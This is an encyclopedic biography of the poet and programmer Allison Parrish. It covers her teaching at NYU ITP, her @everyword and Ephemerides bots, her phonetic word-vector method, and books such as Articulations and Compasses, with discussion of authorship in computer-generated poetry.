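# Allison Parrish: poet, programmer and teacher at New York University

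## Education, jobs and teaching

Allison Parrish is an American poet, programmer and game designer who writes computer programs that generate poems. She teaches at New York University's Interactive Telecommunications Program (ITP), a graduate program in art and technology. Her best-known work is @everyword, a Twitter account that posted English words one at a time from 2007 to 2014. Her books include *Articulations* (2018), a collection of computer-generated poems.

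A computer-generated poem is a text that a program assembles by following a procedure. The programmer chooses the procedure and usually the words it works with. The procedure often involves some chance, so a second run gives a different poem. Most such programs need a corpus, the body of text that a program draws on or learns from. Many also use a language model, a program that assigns probabilities to sequences of words or characters and can generate text from them. In a residency proposal in CultureHub's *Allison Parrish*, Parrish defines a language model more briefly as a model that predicts the next word in a text.

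Parrish uses the term "language model" broadly. In the podcast episode *Beautiful and Useless Coding*, she told Adam Gordon Bell that it covers phone autocomplete, OpenAI's GPT-2 and Tristan Tzara's Dadaist recipe for a poem. Tzara's recipe is to cut up a newspaper article, shake the words in a bag and draw them out. This method predicts words only by their frequency, so a word that appears ten times in the article is ten times as likely to come out first as a word that appears once.

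Parrish considers her programs' output poetry because it draws attention to the surface of language, to what happens on the page and in the mouth, whereas a novel draws attention to plot and character. She granted that plenty of poets do not care about this. She is firmer about authorship. In Vice's *What it Means to Be an ‘Experimental Computer Poet’*, an interview from October 2017, she said that a poem from her program is a poem she wrote, and that nobody credits a painting to Jackson Pollock and a paintbrush. The comparison works best for programs whose vocabulary she supplies herself, since a corpus often contains other people's writing.

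### From a first computer to ITP

Parrish comes from West Bountiful, Utah. She got her first computer, a TRS-80 Color Computer 2, at five and started programming from its manual. At ten she read *The Hobbit* and liked Tolkien's invented languages best. A high school teacher later assigned Gertrude Stein, and Parrish told Bell that these interests together made her later work more or less inevitable. By her own account, she wrote a program as a teenager that turned a source text into lines of verse. e-flux's *Digging and Sinking and Drifting* includes a passage in which she describes nearly every program she has written since as a variation on that one.

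Parrish studied linguistics at the University of California, Berkeley, and earned a BA there, according to O'Reilly's author page, *Allison Parrish*. She told Bell that she also has a computer science degree "from a really, really long time ago" but that linguistics was her main undergraduate degree. She didn't name a school or year, and her remark is the only evidence for the computer science degree, which the O'Reilly and NYU biographies don't mention.

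Parrish then received her master's degree from ITP in 2008, according to NYU ITP's *Allison Parrish* (2022). She began @everyword there in response to a class, and her master's project was titled "New Interfaces for Textual Expression". By the summer of 2009 she was back at ITP, teaching a course called Digital Writing with Python. In *Pythonic Textuality at NYU* (2009), the poet and programmer Nick Montfort approved of her choosing Python for its clarity over Perl, which he called powerful but cryptic. The course ended with a public performance where students read their programs' output aloud.

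For some years she also worked in software. In 2012 she became chief technology officer of Socialbomb, a digital agency in New York, and she later directed software architecture at a company called Kandu. Her first book, *Introduction to Tornado* (2012), written with Mike Dory and Brendan Berg, is a manual for a Python toolkit for running web servers.

Parrish moved into literature as a profession in 2014, when Fordham University made her its Digital Creative Writer-in-Residence, a post she held until 2016. She kept teaching at ITP as an adjunct. In 2015 she also taught in the spring, summer and fall sessions of the School for Poetic Computation (SFPC), a small New York school that treats code as an artistic medium. SFPC's *Allison Parrish* also lists a class on machine learning literacy. She held shorter fellowships and residencies with the Processing Foundation, the Recurse Center, DBRS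 Innovation Labs and an arts studio at Carnegie Mellon University.

She has been an Assistant Arts Professor at ITP since 2016, according to Kris Yotam's wiki's *Allison Parrish*, a copy of her Wikipedia article. The biography from NYU ITP, last edited in July 2025, has "Associate Arts Professor" in its heading but "Assistant Arts Professor" in its text. "Assistant" is also the title in the directory of NYU's Tisch School of the Arts, NYU Tisch's *Allison Parrish*, and in the biography attached to her July 2026 conference talk, Parrish (2026), in *Solar Powered Alba Generator*. The conference biography is the strongest evidence, because it is recent and somebody had revised it to include a prize from 2024. ITP's current faculty list places her among the full-time faculty but gives no rank. Assistant Arts Professor is therefore the safer title to use, although she may have been promoted without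 her other biographies being updated.

### Courses and textbook

Parrish has taught Introduction to Computational Media, ITP's first programming course. On the first day, she tells the class that computer programming is beautiful and useless, meaning that students should take it up for the reasons people take up oil paints or origami. In the same conversation with Bell, she spoke well of programs that help communities organize or scientists work, and saw nothing wrong with programming purely for a salary. She objected to treating it as only a vocational skill.

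The course closest to her own work is Reading and Writing Electronic Text, which teaches Python using text as the material throughout. Students need to have taken the introductory course or have similar experience. NYU ITP's course listing gives fourteen weekly sessions of two and a half hours. Students do weekly exercises and finish with their own project.

According to Parrish's course description, *Reading and Writing Electronic Text* covers lists, dictionaries and functions, then two ways of generating text. The first is grammar-based generation, in which students write templates with blanks that can be filled by other templates, so a few rules can produce a great many sentences. The second is prediction, for which students use neural networks and Markov chains. A Markov chain is a much simpler language model that picks each next item based on what followed the current one in its corpus.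 If "the" appears three times in the corpus, followed twice by "sea" and once by "moon", the program will write "sea" after "the" about two-thirds of the time.

Besides programming, the class studies the history of computer-generated writing, the ethics of authorship, sound symbolism and performance. In another version of the course, Parrish had students propose a poetic form and then generate text that conforms to it, which requires them to state the form's rules precisely enough for a computer to follow.

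Parrish puts her class materials online. For programmers who want to start making things with text, she recommends Tracery, a small language by Kate Compton for writing nested templates. Her own textbook, *Getting Started with Processing.py*, is more about pictures than words. She wrote it with Casey Reas and Ben Fry, and it came out in May 2016. It introduces the Python version of Processing, a programming environment for artists and designers that Reas and Fry created.

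### "Programming is Forgetting"

In October 2016 Parrish gave the keynote at the Open Hardware Summit in Portland, Oregon (OSHWA, *Open Hardware Summit 2016*, 2016). Her talk, "Programming is Forgetting: Toward a New Hacker Ethic", was about what programmers owe to other people. UC Santa Cruz's *R03* (2019) is a graded quiz on the talk.

Parrish starts from *Hackers: Heroes of the Computer Revolution*, a 1984 book by the journalist Steven Levy about enthusiasts who program for the love of it. Levy summarized their outlook as a "hacker ethic". According to this ethic, access to computers should be unlimited and total, and all information should be free. Hackers should mistrust authority, promote decentralization, and judge one another by their hacking, not by "bogus" criteria such as degrees, age, race or position. The last two principles are that people can create art and beauty on a computer,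 and that computers can change lives for the better.

She objects that the first four take too much for granted. A call for total access leaves open who gets it. Information that ought to be free came from somewhere, and somebody had to collect it. Hackers who mistrust authority may still depend on institutions, and their own programs can exercise authority over users. Judging people only by their hacking assumes that everyone had the same chance to join the community.

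Parrish explains why these omissions matter in the second half of the talk, drawing on linguistics, systems thinking and general semantics, a school of thought best known for the maxim that the map is not the territory. Computers work on discrete symbols, so before a program can deal with anything in the world, a person has to measure it, transcribe it or sort it into categories, which means choosing what to record. The program has no access to whatever is left out. This is the "forgetting" in the talk's title, and no amount of care can prevent it, because a record that left nothing out would have to reproduce the whole world.

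Parrish's own materials are a fair example. She compares the sounds of words using a pronouncing dictionary, which lists the speech sounds in each word. The dictionary preserves nothing of anyone's voice, and somebody decided which pronunciations to list. She made much the same point to Bell about data sets in general, saying that their results come from particular decisions people have made. If every program rests on such choices, programmers cannot treat their work as neutral, and she wants them to question themselves as they make it. She replaces Levy's first four principles with four groups of questions.

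| Levy's principle | Parrish's questions, in paraphrase |
|---|---|
| Access to computers should be unlimited and total | Who can use the thing I make? Whom does it leave out, and does it help or hinder access? |
| All information should be free | Whose labor produced my data, and with what biases? Why record this phenomenon, and what do the data omit? |
| Mistrust authority, promote decentralization | What systems of authority does my work put into effect? What support do I rely on, and how does my work support others? |
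| Judge hackers by their hacking | What community do I assume, and which one do I invite? How do my own values show in the work? |

Not everyone accepts Parrish's questions as a replacement for Levy's list. The case for the list is partly historical. The first hackers worked when computers cost millions of dollars and belonged to governments, armed forces and large companies, so demanding access meant demanding that powerful institutions let outsiders in. On this view, Parrish's questions turn a program for changing institutions into private self-examination, and a programmer can ask who is missing, find out, and carry on as before. Another objection is that Levy's book is a straw man, because it is one journalist's romantic picture treated as a description of a whole culture.

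The last charge is the weakest. In a 2021 CACM essay about Levy's 1984 book *Hackers*, the historian Thomas Haigh identifies the book as the source of the much-quoted hacker ethic, so anyone who wants to argue with that ethic has to begin there. The historical defense supports both sides. If machines were so scarce and closely guarded, few people got the chance to hack, and judging people by hacking alone favored those the gatekeepers had already let in. Her fourth group of questions addresses this problem.

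The complaint about questions and imperatives is harder to answer. "Promote decentralization" gives a programmer a direction, but asking what authority a program puts into effect does not. A contented monopolist could answer that question honestly and change nothing. Her questions work better as an addition to Levy's list than as a replacement. They expose harms that programmers cause without noticing, but programmers who have noticed the harm and do not mind it still need a rule.

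In summer 2024, Parrish taught a workshop on "human-scale" natural language processing at the School for Poetic Computation (SFPC). SFPC's *Experimental Writing through Human-Scale Natural Language Models* (2024) describes the workshop from the participants' perspective. Each student put about 1,000 words of their own writing into a shared online document. The contributions, which included poems, journal entries and essays, became the corpus for the whole class. Everyone knew whose labor had produced the data, because the contributors were in the class and had agreed to take part.

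The students then used notebooks of Python code to filter, cut up and recombine the text, and to build Markov models from it. They also learned about vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent words or lines so that similar ones are close together, and about interpolation, which means finding points in between. For one exercise they labeled the grammar of several hundred words by hand, which gave them a small sample of the human labor behind commercial AI systems, and put the labeled words into Tracery templates. One student made stanzas only from words that begin with a breathy sound. Another wrote a poem in the form of a to-do list, starting each line with an imperative such as "call" or "go" and taking the rest from the corpus. During readings, participants kept recognizing scraps of their own writing in other people's poems. A corpus of that size cannot produce text as fluent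 as a commercial system's, but it lets students trace where a line came from, which is probably more useful in a writing class.

### Rewordable and the Maverick Award

Parrish designed the word game Rewordable with Adam Simon and Tim Szetela. They raised money for it on Kickstarter, and Penguin Random House's imprint Clarkson Potter published it in August 2017. The date comes from NYU's biography and the Vice interview, published two months after the release.

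Recognition for her work as a whole came mostly from the field of electronic literature, meaning writing made for and with computers. The *Village Voice* named her "Best Maker of Poetry Bots" in 2016. In July 2024 the Electronic Literature Organization gave her its Maverick Award, which Nelson and Krauth announced at the organization's annual conference (*Announcing the 2024 ELO Awards*, 2024). The prize is for writers, artists, programmers and others who make a singular contribution to the field by an unconventional path, and candidates cannot nominate themselves.

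The four judges, Talan Memmott, Deena Larsen, Chris Funkhouser and Erik Zepka, explained their choice in the *2024 ELO (Un)Linked Conference Proceedings* (2024). They praised Parrish for working in both print and electronic literature, as a critic as well as a poet, and credited @everyword with opening the way for later bots that work through a database post by post. They also quoted an interview in which Parrish said that at ITP she is the person interested in poetry, which she called her "gimmick" there. Among literary people, she said, she is an outsider with no doctorate in English and no degree in poetry, and they notice her computing.

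## The Twitter bots: @everyword and The Ephemerides

@everyword started as a joke in one of Parrish's classes at ITP. The class was discussing *Every Icon*, a web artwork by John F. Simon that has been running since 1997. It shows a grid of 32 by 32 squares, each black or white, and works through every possible arrangement. Parrish told Garcia, in *Twitter Poems from Outer Space*, that this gave her the "cheeky idea" of posting every word on Twitter, which was then about a year old. Her project could be finished, unlike *Every Icon*, whose 1,024 squares have 2 to the power of 1,024 possible arrangements, a number with 309 digits.

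### How @everyword worked

Parrish wrote the bot, a program that posts to a social media account automatically, in about an afternoon, according to Fusion's June 2014 interview, *Say Goodbye to Mysterious Twitter Sensation @Everyword*. She published a version of the code with instructions, which ecosyste.ms' *Everyword Bot* reproduces. One text file holds the words, one to a line, and a second holds the position of the next word. A scheduling program starts the script every half hour. The script looks up the position, posts the word on that line and advances the position by one. If Twitter rejects the post, the position stays the same, so the script tries that word again on the next run, which delays the rest of the list by half an hour.

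@everyword tweeted its first word, "a", on 30 November 2007 (Kotaku, 2014). The Paris Review's *The Final Word* (2014) gives the first tweet as "blasphemous", from September 2007. That date must be wrong, because Twitter numbered tweets in order and "blasphemous" has a higher number than "a". The last word in ordinary alphabetical order was "zymurgy", the chemistry of brewing, tweeted at 2:30 a.m. on 7 June 2014, according to Liu's *After the last word* (2014).

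That makes 2,381 days, or 114,288 half-hour slots in which the bot could post. P-DPA's *@everyword*, an entry in an online archive of publishing projects, counts 109,229 tweets. About 5,060 slots, or 4.4 percent, passed without a new word, which adds up to 105 days of delay. Rejected posts would explain the gap if the original script handled errors as the published one does. Nield's *Seven years on, @everyword finishes tweeting the dictionary* quotes a post in which Parrish also mentioned failures that interrupted service.

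Parrish found the word list online and later could not remember where. In the Electronic Literature Directory's *@everyword*, she says only that "It's not the OED." She promised that the account would tweet every word in the English language, but she can hardly have meant this literally, since no list could include them all. As an undergraduate she had a job transcribing children's conversations, and she told Fusion how hard it was to decide where one word ended and the next began. She concluded that people settle what counts as a word by social convention.

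### The words after "zymurgy"

The bot posted "éclair" half an hour after "zymurgy" and continued as far as "étui", a small case for needles. Nield presumed that a bug in the software or the word list caused this.

The sorting order is a better explanation. Computers store letters as numbers. In Unicode, the standard that assigns numbers to characters, the lowercase letters a to z are 97 to 122 and é is 233, so a program that sorts by number alone will put é after z. *Simple word indexer (10)*, a programmer's notes on building a search tool, describes this result and calls the sorting method old-fashioned. The extra words fit this explanation, since the first and last of them both started with é. Under the same rule, a word like "café" would have appeared among the c's, because its accent is on the last letter.

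Before the end, Parrish promised Fusion "a little twist ending" that would annoy people who did not understand why those words were last and please people who did. She did not mention sorting, but that was probably the explanation she had in mind. Know Your Meme's *Everyword* gives the length of the list as 109,229, which may or may not include the accented words, but there were too few of them to affect the arithmetic.

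### How people read it

For its first few years the bot had almost no readers, and Parrish did not follow it for the first year. Kotaku reports about 100 followers in 2010 and 500 in 2011, when Gawker profiled the project. By June 2014 it had over 95,000 according to Know Your Meme and nearly 100,000 according to Kotaku. A 2016 statement in The NEXT's *Everyword* says the account gained more than 100,000. P-DPA gives an undated figure of 78,300, which is probably an earlier count.

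In 2011 Parrish called @everyword a "snarky stunt" that made fun of Twitter's needless verbosity, but in 2014 she said she had wanted to satirize the brevity of its messages. In both explanations she was responding to the idea that people used Twitter to post trivia, such as what was in their sandwiches. She told Vice that she was also answering people who complained about this, by asking how their picture of Twitter fit with every possible word being on it.

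She also had more serious questions about what a word means by itself and what happens to it in a personal feed, where every follower sees it next to different posts. Her example, which Kotaku quotes from a Guardian interview, is the word "super" appearing just before a post about a school superintendent or a Superman movie.

Followers supplied their own context for the words. When the bot posted "sorry", people answered as if it had apologized. Parrish thought most of them were using the word as a cue for a joke rather than addressing the bot. People answered "yesterday" with the next words of the Beatles song. Others told the account to keep going, and dozens commented on "z", many lamenting that the end was near.

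Less surprisingly, the three most shared words in June 2014 were "sex", "weed" and "vagina". "Sex" got over 2,000 retweets. All three come from the last third of the alphabet. @everyword had almost no followers when it tweeted words near the beginning, so the retweet counts reflect the size of the audience as well as the appeal of the word.

Some readers found that the words matched their lives. In *What we learned from a 7-year tour of @everyword*, Klee (2014) recalls scrolling past "whatever" when bored and "congratulations" when proud. Parrish had seen people treat the bot as an oracle. Chance can account for this, because with tens of thousands of feeds and a new word every half hour, someone was bound to find a match, and people mention the matches. The slow pace also helped. I Love E-Poetry, a site of short essays on electronic literature, describes "skirmish" appearing beside a post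 about spending cuts in higher education, and notes that a bot posting every other minute would have left little room for other people's tweets between its own.

### Copies, and a theory of bots

@everyword was easy to copy, and many people did. In June 2014 I Love E-Poetry listed twelve bots it had inspired, including Dutch and Arabic versions and one that put an obscenity before each word. @everyletter finished the alphabet in about three minutes. @everyunicode set out to post all 1,114,112 codes in Unicode, one every half hour, which would take 63 years. Mike Dory, who had written the Tornado manual with Parrish, made a bot that tried to define each word as @everyword posted it, until it broke on "urinalysis". One of the twelve was Parrish's own @PowerVocabTweet, which made up words and gave them plausible definitions. The form became common enough that a programmer, srhbutts, published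 a kit for it, *Every-Word Ruby Twitter Bot*, which only requires the user to choose a word to combine with all the others.

In a talk in March 2016, Parrish set out a theory of such bots, borrowed from an essay by Iain Borden that treats skateboarding as a way of criticizing architecture by using it. According to Montfort (2016), in *Language Hacking at SXSW Interactive*, she argued that the most interesting bots similarly use Twitter to act out a critique of the banal corporate system that its makers and compliant users had turned it into. This fits @everyword fairly well, since it followed the site's rules exactly but posted nothing the site was meant for.

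### The book

Instar Books published *@Everyword: The Book* in 2015. It looks like a dictionary, but instead of a definition, each entry gives the time the bot posted the word and how many likes and retweets it received. e-flux calls it a picture of the social life of language. It is also a record of the account's growth.

In the introduction, which e-flux quotes at length, Parrish calls @everyword trans literature. She writes that for most of her life, being trans consisted mainly of worrying that some small part of her behavior might be a "tell". Stories came to seem dangerous, because anything heartfelt would give her away, so she stopped writing them. Still interested in language, she turned to programs that let her "speak without having to say anything at all". She argues that other writers "whom language leaves behind" also often write with procedures or with other people's words. Her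 example is the novelist Kathy Acker, who said she ran into the language of others because she was unspeakable.

A follower could not have guessed any of this from an alphabetical list. Plenty of people write with procedures for other reasons, and Parrish allows for that by saying "often" of other writers and "in part" of herself. A text designed to give nothing away would not show its motive, so the argument has to rest on her own account of why she made it.

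Parrish had recently come out when @everyword ended, and the project's success made it harder for her to hide. Journalists wanted to talk to her, but she turned down any interview that involved photographs or recordings because she dreaded being led into a conversation about being trans.

### The Ephemerides and "semantic space"

By 2015 Parrish was trying to get computer-generated writing away from jokes. She told Garcia that satire is easy for a program because it is partly mimicry. The joke, she said, is that a genre is predictable enough for a computer to imitate. Readers tend to admire procedural poetry for its cleverness and do not expect it to move them. Parrish thought it could move them, and that it was especially good at evoking "vertigo in the face of the infinite".

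Parrish launched The Ephemerides that year on Twitter and Tumblr. Its title is the plural of "ephemeris," a table of planets' positions. Each post paired a short generated poem with a picture that the bot picked at random from OPUS, a NASA database of images from space probes. Most of the pictures were unprocessed black-and-white shots of Jupiter, Saturn, asteroids or plain gray space. The poems drew on two old books from Project Gutenberg, a free online library of public-domain works: Sepharial's *Astrology*, a guide to casting horoscopes, and R. M. Ballantyne's *The Ocean and Its Wonders*.

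Parrish credited the books for much of the mood and said that texts by Charles Dickens and Dr. Seuss would have produced very different poems. She adjusted the program to make its grammar smoother but left some glitches because she liked the texture. McNeil wrote in *Turning Poetry into Art* that the posts suggested the pensive inner monologue of a sentient spacecraft. The bot stopped in 2017 because of changes to Twitter's API, the interface that lets outside programs post.

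Parrish explained the thinking behind such work in a 2015 talk at the Eyeo festival, "Exploring (Semantic) Space with (Literal) Robots". Semantic space is her term for everything language could express, with every possible string of words as a point in it. Existing writing fills a few crowded regions, and most of the rest is empty because people would call what is there nonsense or would never think of writing it. She said that exploring means traveling through the unknown, which is inhospitable by definition, so explorers need special equipment. Just as space agencies send probes where people cannot survive, Parrish sends programs into the empty regions of language, since a program has few built-in assumptions about which words belong together. She later told Vice that both kinds of machine send back telemetry about what they find.

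This is why she has no interest in imitating human poems. A program that writes convincing sonnets repeats what people have already done. Abramovich, in *Robots Write Experimental Poetry*, quotes her calling it "a plainly boring task" that nobody should attempt. Parrish also thinks that whether a sentence makes sense depends on what readers can make of the words, and isn't a property of the sentence that a machine could test for. She wants to expand what readers can make sense of.

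The comparison with space probes is limited, because a probe photographs a moon that already exists, while The Ephemerides built its poems from language that two people had written. Parrish's work on the grammar also brought the poems closer to ordinary English. In practice, she aims for text that is strange but that a reader can still interpret. Random letters would be further from human writing, but few people would read them twice.

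Exploration also has a bad history, which Parrish addressed in *Our Arrival*, a novel she generated in November 2015. She made it for National Novel Generation Month, an event in which programmers write code that produces 50,000 words of fiction. The novel is the diary of an expedition through imaginary places. Her program collected over 5,700 sentences from Project Gutenberg that had a natural object or phenomenon as their subject and did not mention people, then randomly swapped their grammatical parts. In an example from her essay for *Ninth Letter*, the program combines "On either side the walls were steep and rocky" and "These sounds of woe were full of meaning" to make "The walls were full of meaning". It also keeps track of each sentence's topic, so that a later "it" has something to refer to.

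The same essay explains why the landscape is empty. Parrish's ancestors were Mormon pioneers, refugees who drove out the people already living in Utah. While she was writing the novel, the Mormon church declared members in same-sex relationships apostates, and she took this to mean people like her were not welcome in the place she still thought of as home. The novel's two characters, "I" and "you", can travel as far as they like without displacing anyone, and every version of their journey ends in a homecoming.

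## Articulations and the later books of generated poetry

By 2016 Parrish was writing poems by turning each word into a vector, a list of numbers, and doing arithmetic on the vectors. Engineers mostly use vectors to analyze text, such as grouping documents by topic. In the abstract of a 2017 talk, *Experimental Creative Writing with the Vectorized Word*, Parrish proposed using them as raw material instead, much as a sound engineer works on a recording.

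### Averaging two books

One way to get a vector for a word is to count how often it occurs in different contexts. Parrish described this to Bell as a very large spreadsheet with a row for every word and a column for every context, such as the gap between "the" and "of". Each cell holds the number of times the word occurs in that context, and the row is the word's vector. "Tuesday" and "Wednesday" get similar rows because people use them in similar contexts.

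A vector also gives a position, as two numbers fix a point on a sheet of paper. The formula for the distance between two points works with fifty or three hundred numbers as well. Words with similar uses lie close together, and the direction from one word to another can also carry meaning. In Parrish's example, the line from "France" to "Paris" points to "Berlin" if it starts from "Germany" instead. This finding came from the research behind Word2Vec, a Google tool that trains a neural network to produce word vectors.

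Parrish used Word2Vec for "Frankenstein-Genesis", which the trans poetry journal *Vetch* published in autumn 2016. The poem starts from a passage of Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* and the opening of Genesis. The program takes a weighted average of the words' vectors, so that one text gradually emerges from the other. e-flux compares the poem to a crossfade between two recordings.

Real word vectors are long, but made-up ones with two numbers each can show how averaging works. If one word is at (2, 8) and another is at (6, 4), an even blend is at (4, 6), and three parts of the first to one of the second gives (3, 7). A word rarely sits at exactly the resulting point, so a program has to use the nearest one in its vocabulary. Word2Vec's vocabulary is modern, which probably explains why "keyloggers", "helluva" and "blitzed" appear in blends of Shelley and the Bible.

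For *The Average Novel* (2017), Parrish averaged the vectors of every Project Gutenberg file labeled as fiction, and the result was mostly the word "and". She published it with a note saying she didn't like it but thought the attempt was worth documenting.

### Vectors for sound

Word2Vec deals with meaning. In *Articulations and Compasses*, Parrish says that meaning is a secondary feature of poetry for her, and that as a child she always got her lowest test scores in reading comprehension. Her linguistics degree had given her another way to compare words, and in October 2017 she published *Poetic Sound Similarity Vectors Using Phonetic Features*, which describes a method for making vectors out of sound.

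The method starts with the speech sounds in the CMU Pronouncing Dictionary, which has 133,852 entries. Spelling would be a poor guide to sound, since "there" contains all of "here" but does not rhyme with it. The program then replaces each sound with its phonetic features, which mostly describe how the mouth and throat produce it. B has three features: the speaker uses both lips, stops the air, and vibrates the vocal cords. P shares the first two but is voiceless.

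Next, the program pairs every feature of each sound with every feature of the sound after it. Parrish calls these pairs "interleaved feature bigrams". They record some of the order of the sounds and reflect how speakers pronounce a sound differently depending on its neighbors. The program pairs markers at the beginning and end of the word in the same way. It also goes through the word backward, so that "tack" and "cat" come out as similar.

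Finally, it counts how often each pair occurs in each word. The dictionary contains 949 different pairs, so every word has 949 counts, most of them zero. Parrish reduced these to 50 numbers with principal components analysis, a standard technique that replaces many overlapping measurements with a few combined ones. She settled on 50 by trial and error.

Parrish uses "back", "pack" and "hack" to explain why she needed features. Each word differs from the other two by one letter and one sound, so a program that compares only letters or whole sounds would rate all three pairs as equally similar. Most people would say that "back" sounds more like "pack" than like "hack". The table shows this comparison using her list of features. It is only an illustration and leaves out the backward pass and the reduction to 50 numbers.

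| Part of the word | Pairs in "back" | Shared with "pack" | Shared with "hack" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start marker and first consonant | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| First consonant and vowel | 12 | 8 | 0 |
| Vowel and final K sound | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Final K sound and end marker | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 30 | 25 | 15 |

To compare two vectors, Parrish used cosine similarity, which measures how closely their directions match. For counts like these, the similarity ranges from 0, when the vectors have nothing in common, to 1. "Pack" also has 30 pairs, so its similarity to "back" is 25/30, or 0.83. "Hack" has 25, because its first sound has two features, and its similarity to "back" is 15/√(30 × 25), or 0.55.

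### How well the method works

Parrish tested her vectors on experiments from 1973, in which Paul Vitz and Brenda Winkler asked speakers of American English to rate how alike words sounded on a scale from 0 to 4. Vitz and Winkler had also devised a formula to predict the ratings. In their third experiment, Parrish's similarities correlated with the ratings at 0.958, compared with 0.917 for the formula (1 would be perfect agreement). The formula did slightly better in the second experiment, at 0.795 compared with 0.776, and much better in the first, which used words of one syllable, at 0.941 compared with 0.646.

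Parrish concluded that the vectors reflect common sense about sound but need work on short words. That seems fair, and the weakness matters less for lines of verse, which are much longer. But the ratings were all of single words, so they are only indirect evidence about lines.

In *PWESUITE*, Zouhar, Chang and colleagues (2023) drew on Parrish's paper to design six tests for phonetic word embeddings, their term for vectors of this kind. They tested eleven kinds of vector. Parrish's came fifth with an overall score of 0.53, ahead of all four kinds based on meaning but far behind the winner's 0.84. The winner had an advantage because its training used the same measure of distance between sounds that two of the tests use as their standard. Parrish's vectors agreed better with human ratings, scoring 0.74 to the winner's 0.65.

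They did badly on rhyme. A classifier that used them to decide whether two words rhyme was right 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. This is probably because rhyme depends on everything from the last stressed syllable onward. Parrish's features do not include stress, and apart from the two markers, the counts do not record where in a word a pair occurs.

Parrish had designed the vectors for writing, and the paper covers that use at greater length. Adding the vectors for "sub" and "marine" gives a point whose nearest word is "submarine". "Fizz" plus "theology" gives "physiology", and "Wordsworth" minus "word" gives "disregards". She also "tinted" Robert Frost's "The Road Not Taken", by analogy with tinting a photograph. In studies of sound symbolism, people match the nonsense word "kiki" with spiky shapes and "bouba" with round ones. Parrish added 0.8 times the vector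 for "kiki" to the vector for each word of the poem, then replaced the word with the dictionary entry nearest the result. "I took the one less traveled by" became "I kupek the one leckey keevil bacchi". For the round version she had to use "babu", since the dictionary has no "bouba", and the line became "I bocook the one babu traveled ba".

### Articulations

The same steps work on any string of speech sounds. In the paper's last experiment, Parrish joined the pronunciations of all the words in a line of verse and treated the line as one long word. She had to leave out lines containing words missing from the dictionary.

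*Articulations* applies the method to over two million lines of poetry from Project Gutenberg. Counterpath published it in January 2018 as the third book in Using Electricity, a series of computer-generated books. The series takes its name from a line in "A House of Dust", a computer poem that Alison Knowles and James Tenney made in 1967.

The first part, "Tongues", is a single prose poem of 72 pages. In *Articulations*, a short account published with an excerpt from an unused version, Parrish explains how the program wrote it. The program picks a line at random, finds the line in the corpus that sounds most like it, and adds that to the text. It then finds the closest match to the new line, and so on, never using a line twice. Parrish calls this a "random walk", although the program chooses only the first line at random.

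The program can't repeat a line, so once it has used the closest ones it has to choose lines that are slightly less close, and the sound gradually changes. In the unused version, a long run of lines built on "far away" leads to "very far away", then to lines full of "very", then to lines full of "every", and ends at "forever and ever, amen". Rhizome's *An Excess of Consciousness*, a review from July 2018, quotes a noisier passage from the published book: "Clatter, spatter, dash and patter, in tattered cloak of army pattern". Each line is a piece of grammatical English that a person wrote, so the poem often seems about to make sense, and Rhizome found one stretch that nearly did for about a page.

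"Trees", the second part, consists of twenty-five shorter poems. Here the vectors represent each line's structure and parts of speech, and the program groups lines that are built alike. In the ninth poem, "Wring one repentant moan" comes just before "Thinking one serious thought". Both have a verb, "one", an adjective and a noun. The effect is subtler than in "Tongues", and a reader who isn't looking for the grammar could easily miss what connects the lines.

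### Who composes a generated poem?

Rhizome, a digital art organization, liked the book but said that in Parrish's process "the poet is neither author nor composer" of the text. Its reviewer used the poet Charles Hartman's definition of composing as putting independent elements together in a meaningful arrangement. When Ted Berrigan cut up and rearranged lines for his *Sonnets* in the 1960s, he decided where they went, so he was still the composer. Parrish wrote a program and chose its corpus, but the program arranged the text.

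The review acknowledges that Parrish would disagree and quotes her remark to Vice about Pollock and his paintbrush. It then asks when an algorithm would deserve credit as a co-author, for instance if the poet had not written it. Other readers put the program somewhere between tool and author. Ploughshares' *Language and the Algorithm* says that *Articulations* "was not constructed by a human alone", and Reboot's *Computational Poetry ft. Allison Parrish* calls computer-generated text a collaboration between a programmer and a machine.

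Parrish told Vice that people who make algorithms are responsible for what the algorithms do, good or bad. If a programmer has to answer for a bot that harasses people, it would be odd to credit the program, rather than the programmer, for a good poem.

Such a book also involves more human work than Rhizome's division allows for. Heflin (2020), in *AI-generated literature and the vectorized Word*, traces the author's labor through four stages: turning material into data, turning data into vectors, generating the text, and putting it on pages. For *Articulations*, Parrish extracted the lines, decided what would count as similar, and wrote the rule for the walk. She also ran the program several times, and the book contains only one of the versions.

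As Rhizome says, Parrish did not place the lines one by one. But her rule determined every step after the first, and the program could not assess whether an arrangement was meaningful. If composing requires a meaningful arrangement, only Parrish could be the composer.

The paintbrush comparison is weaker for *Articulations*, because other poets wrote every line that went into it. Rhizome argues that an edition tracing the lines to their sources would defeat the book's purpose, and places Parrish in a modernist tradition of pilfering that includes Ezra Pound and James Joyce. This is a reasonable defense of the reading experience, and the lines are in the public domain. But in 2016 Parrish told programmers to ask whose labor produced their data, and a reader of "Tongues" can't tell who wrote the lines it draws on.

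### Compasses

*Compasses*, a chapbook that Andreas Bülhoff published in his series *sync* in 2019, contains new words. With Parrish's 2017 vectors, the program could only return existing text, because it had to look up the nearest word or line. For *Compasses*, Parrish designed a machine learning model that can also work in the other direction, producing a spelling from a set of phonetic values. NVIDIA's page on *22 Compasses*, a collection of these poems dated 2019 to 2021, describes the model as one of spelling and phonetics.

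Each poem begins with the names of the members of a well-known quartet. The model averages the sounds of these names and spells the results as new words. e-flux picks out "senticels", which could be a lost tarot suit, and "adtician", which might be a procedure in mathematics. Both are easy to pronounce and look like real words the reader doesn't know. The four names and the words between them sit in the middle of an otherwise blank page, an arrangement that e-flux compares to a tarot spread. NYU Tisch's *ITP Faculty Wins Ars Electronica Award* (2021) calls the work concrete poetry, in which the layout is part of the poem.

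*Compasses* received an Honorary Mention in the Artificial Intelligence & Life Art category of the Prix Ars Electronica, an Austrian prize for art that uses technology (Ars Electronica, 2021). The top prize went to *Cloud Studies* by the research group Forensic Architecture.

### Wendit Tnce Inf

In 2019 Parrish also generated *Ahe Thd Yearidy Ti Isa*, a novel consisting of 50,000 small images that look like printed words but cannot be read. Writing of this kind is called asemic. She used the technique again for *Wendit Tnce Inf* (2022), a book of asemic prose poems that she made with James Ryan, who runs Aleator Press in Minneapolis.

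Both works use generative adversarial networks (GANs), which are pairs of neural networks trained against each other. One network turns a list of random numbers into an image. The other receives a mixture of these images and real ones from a training set, and is trained to tell them apart. Whenever the second network succeeds, the first is adjusted, until its images closely resemble the real ones without copying them. The input list is also a vector, and similar lists generally produce similar images.

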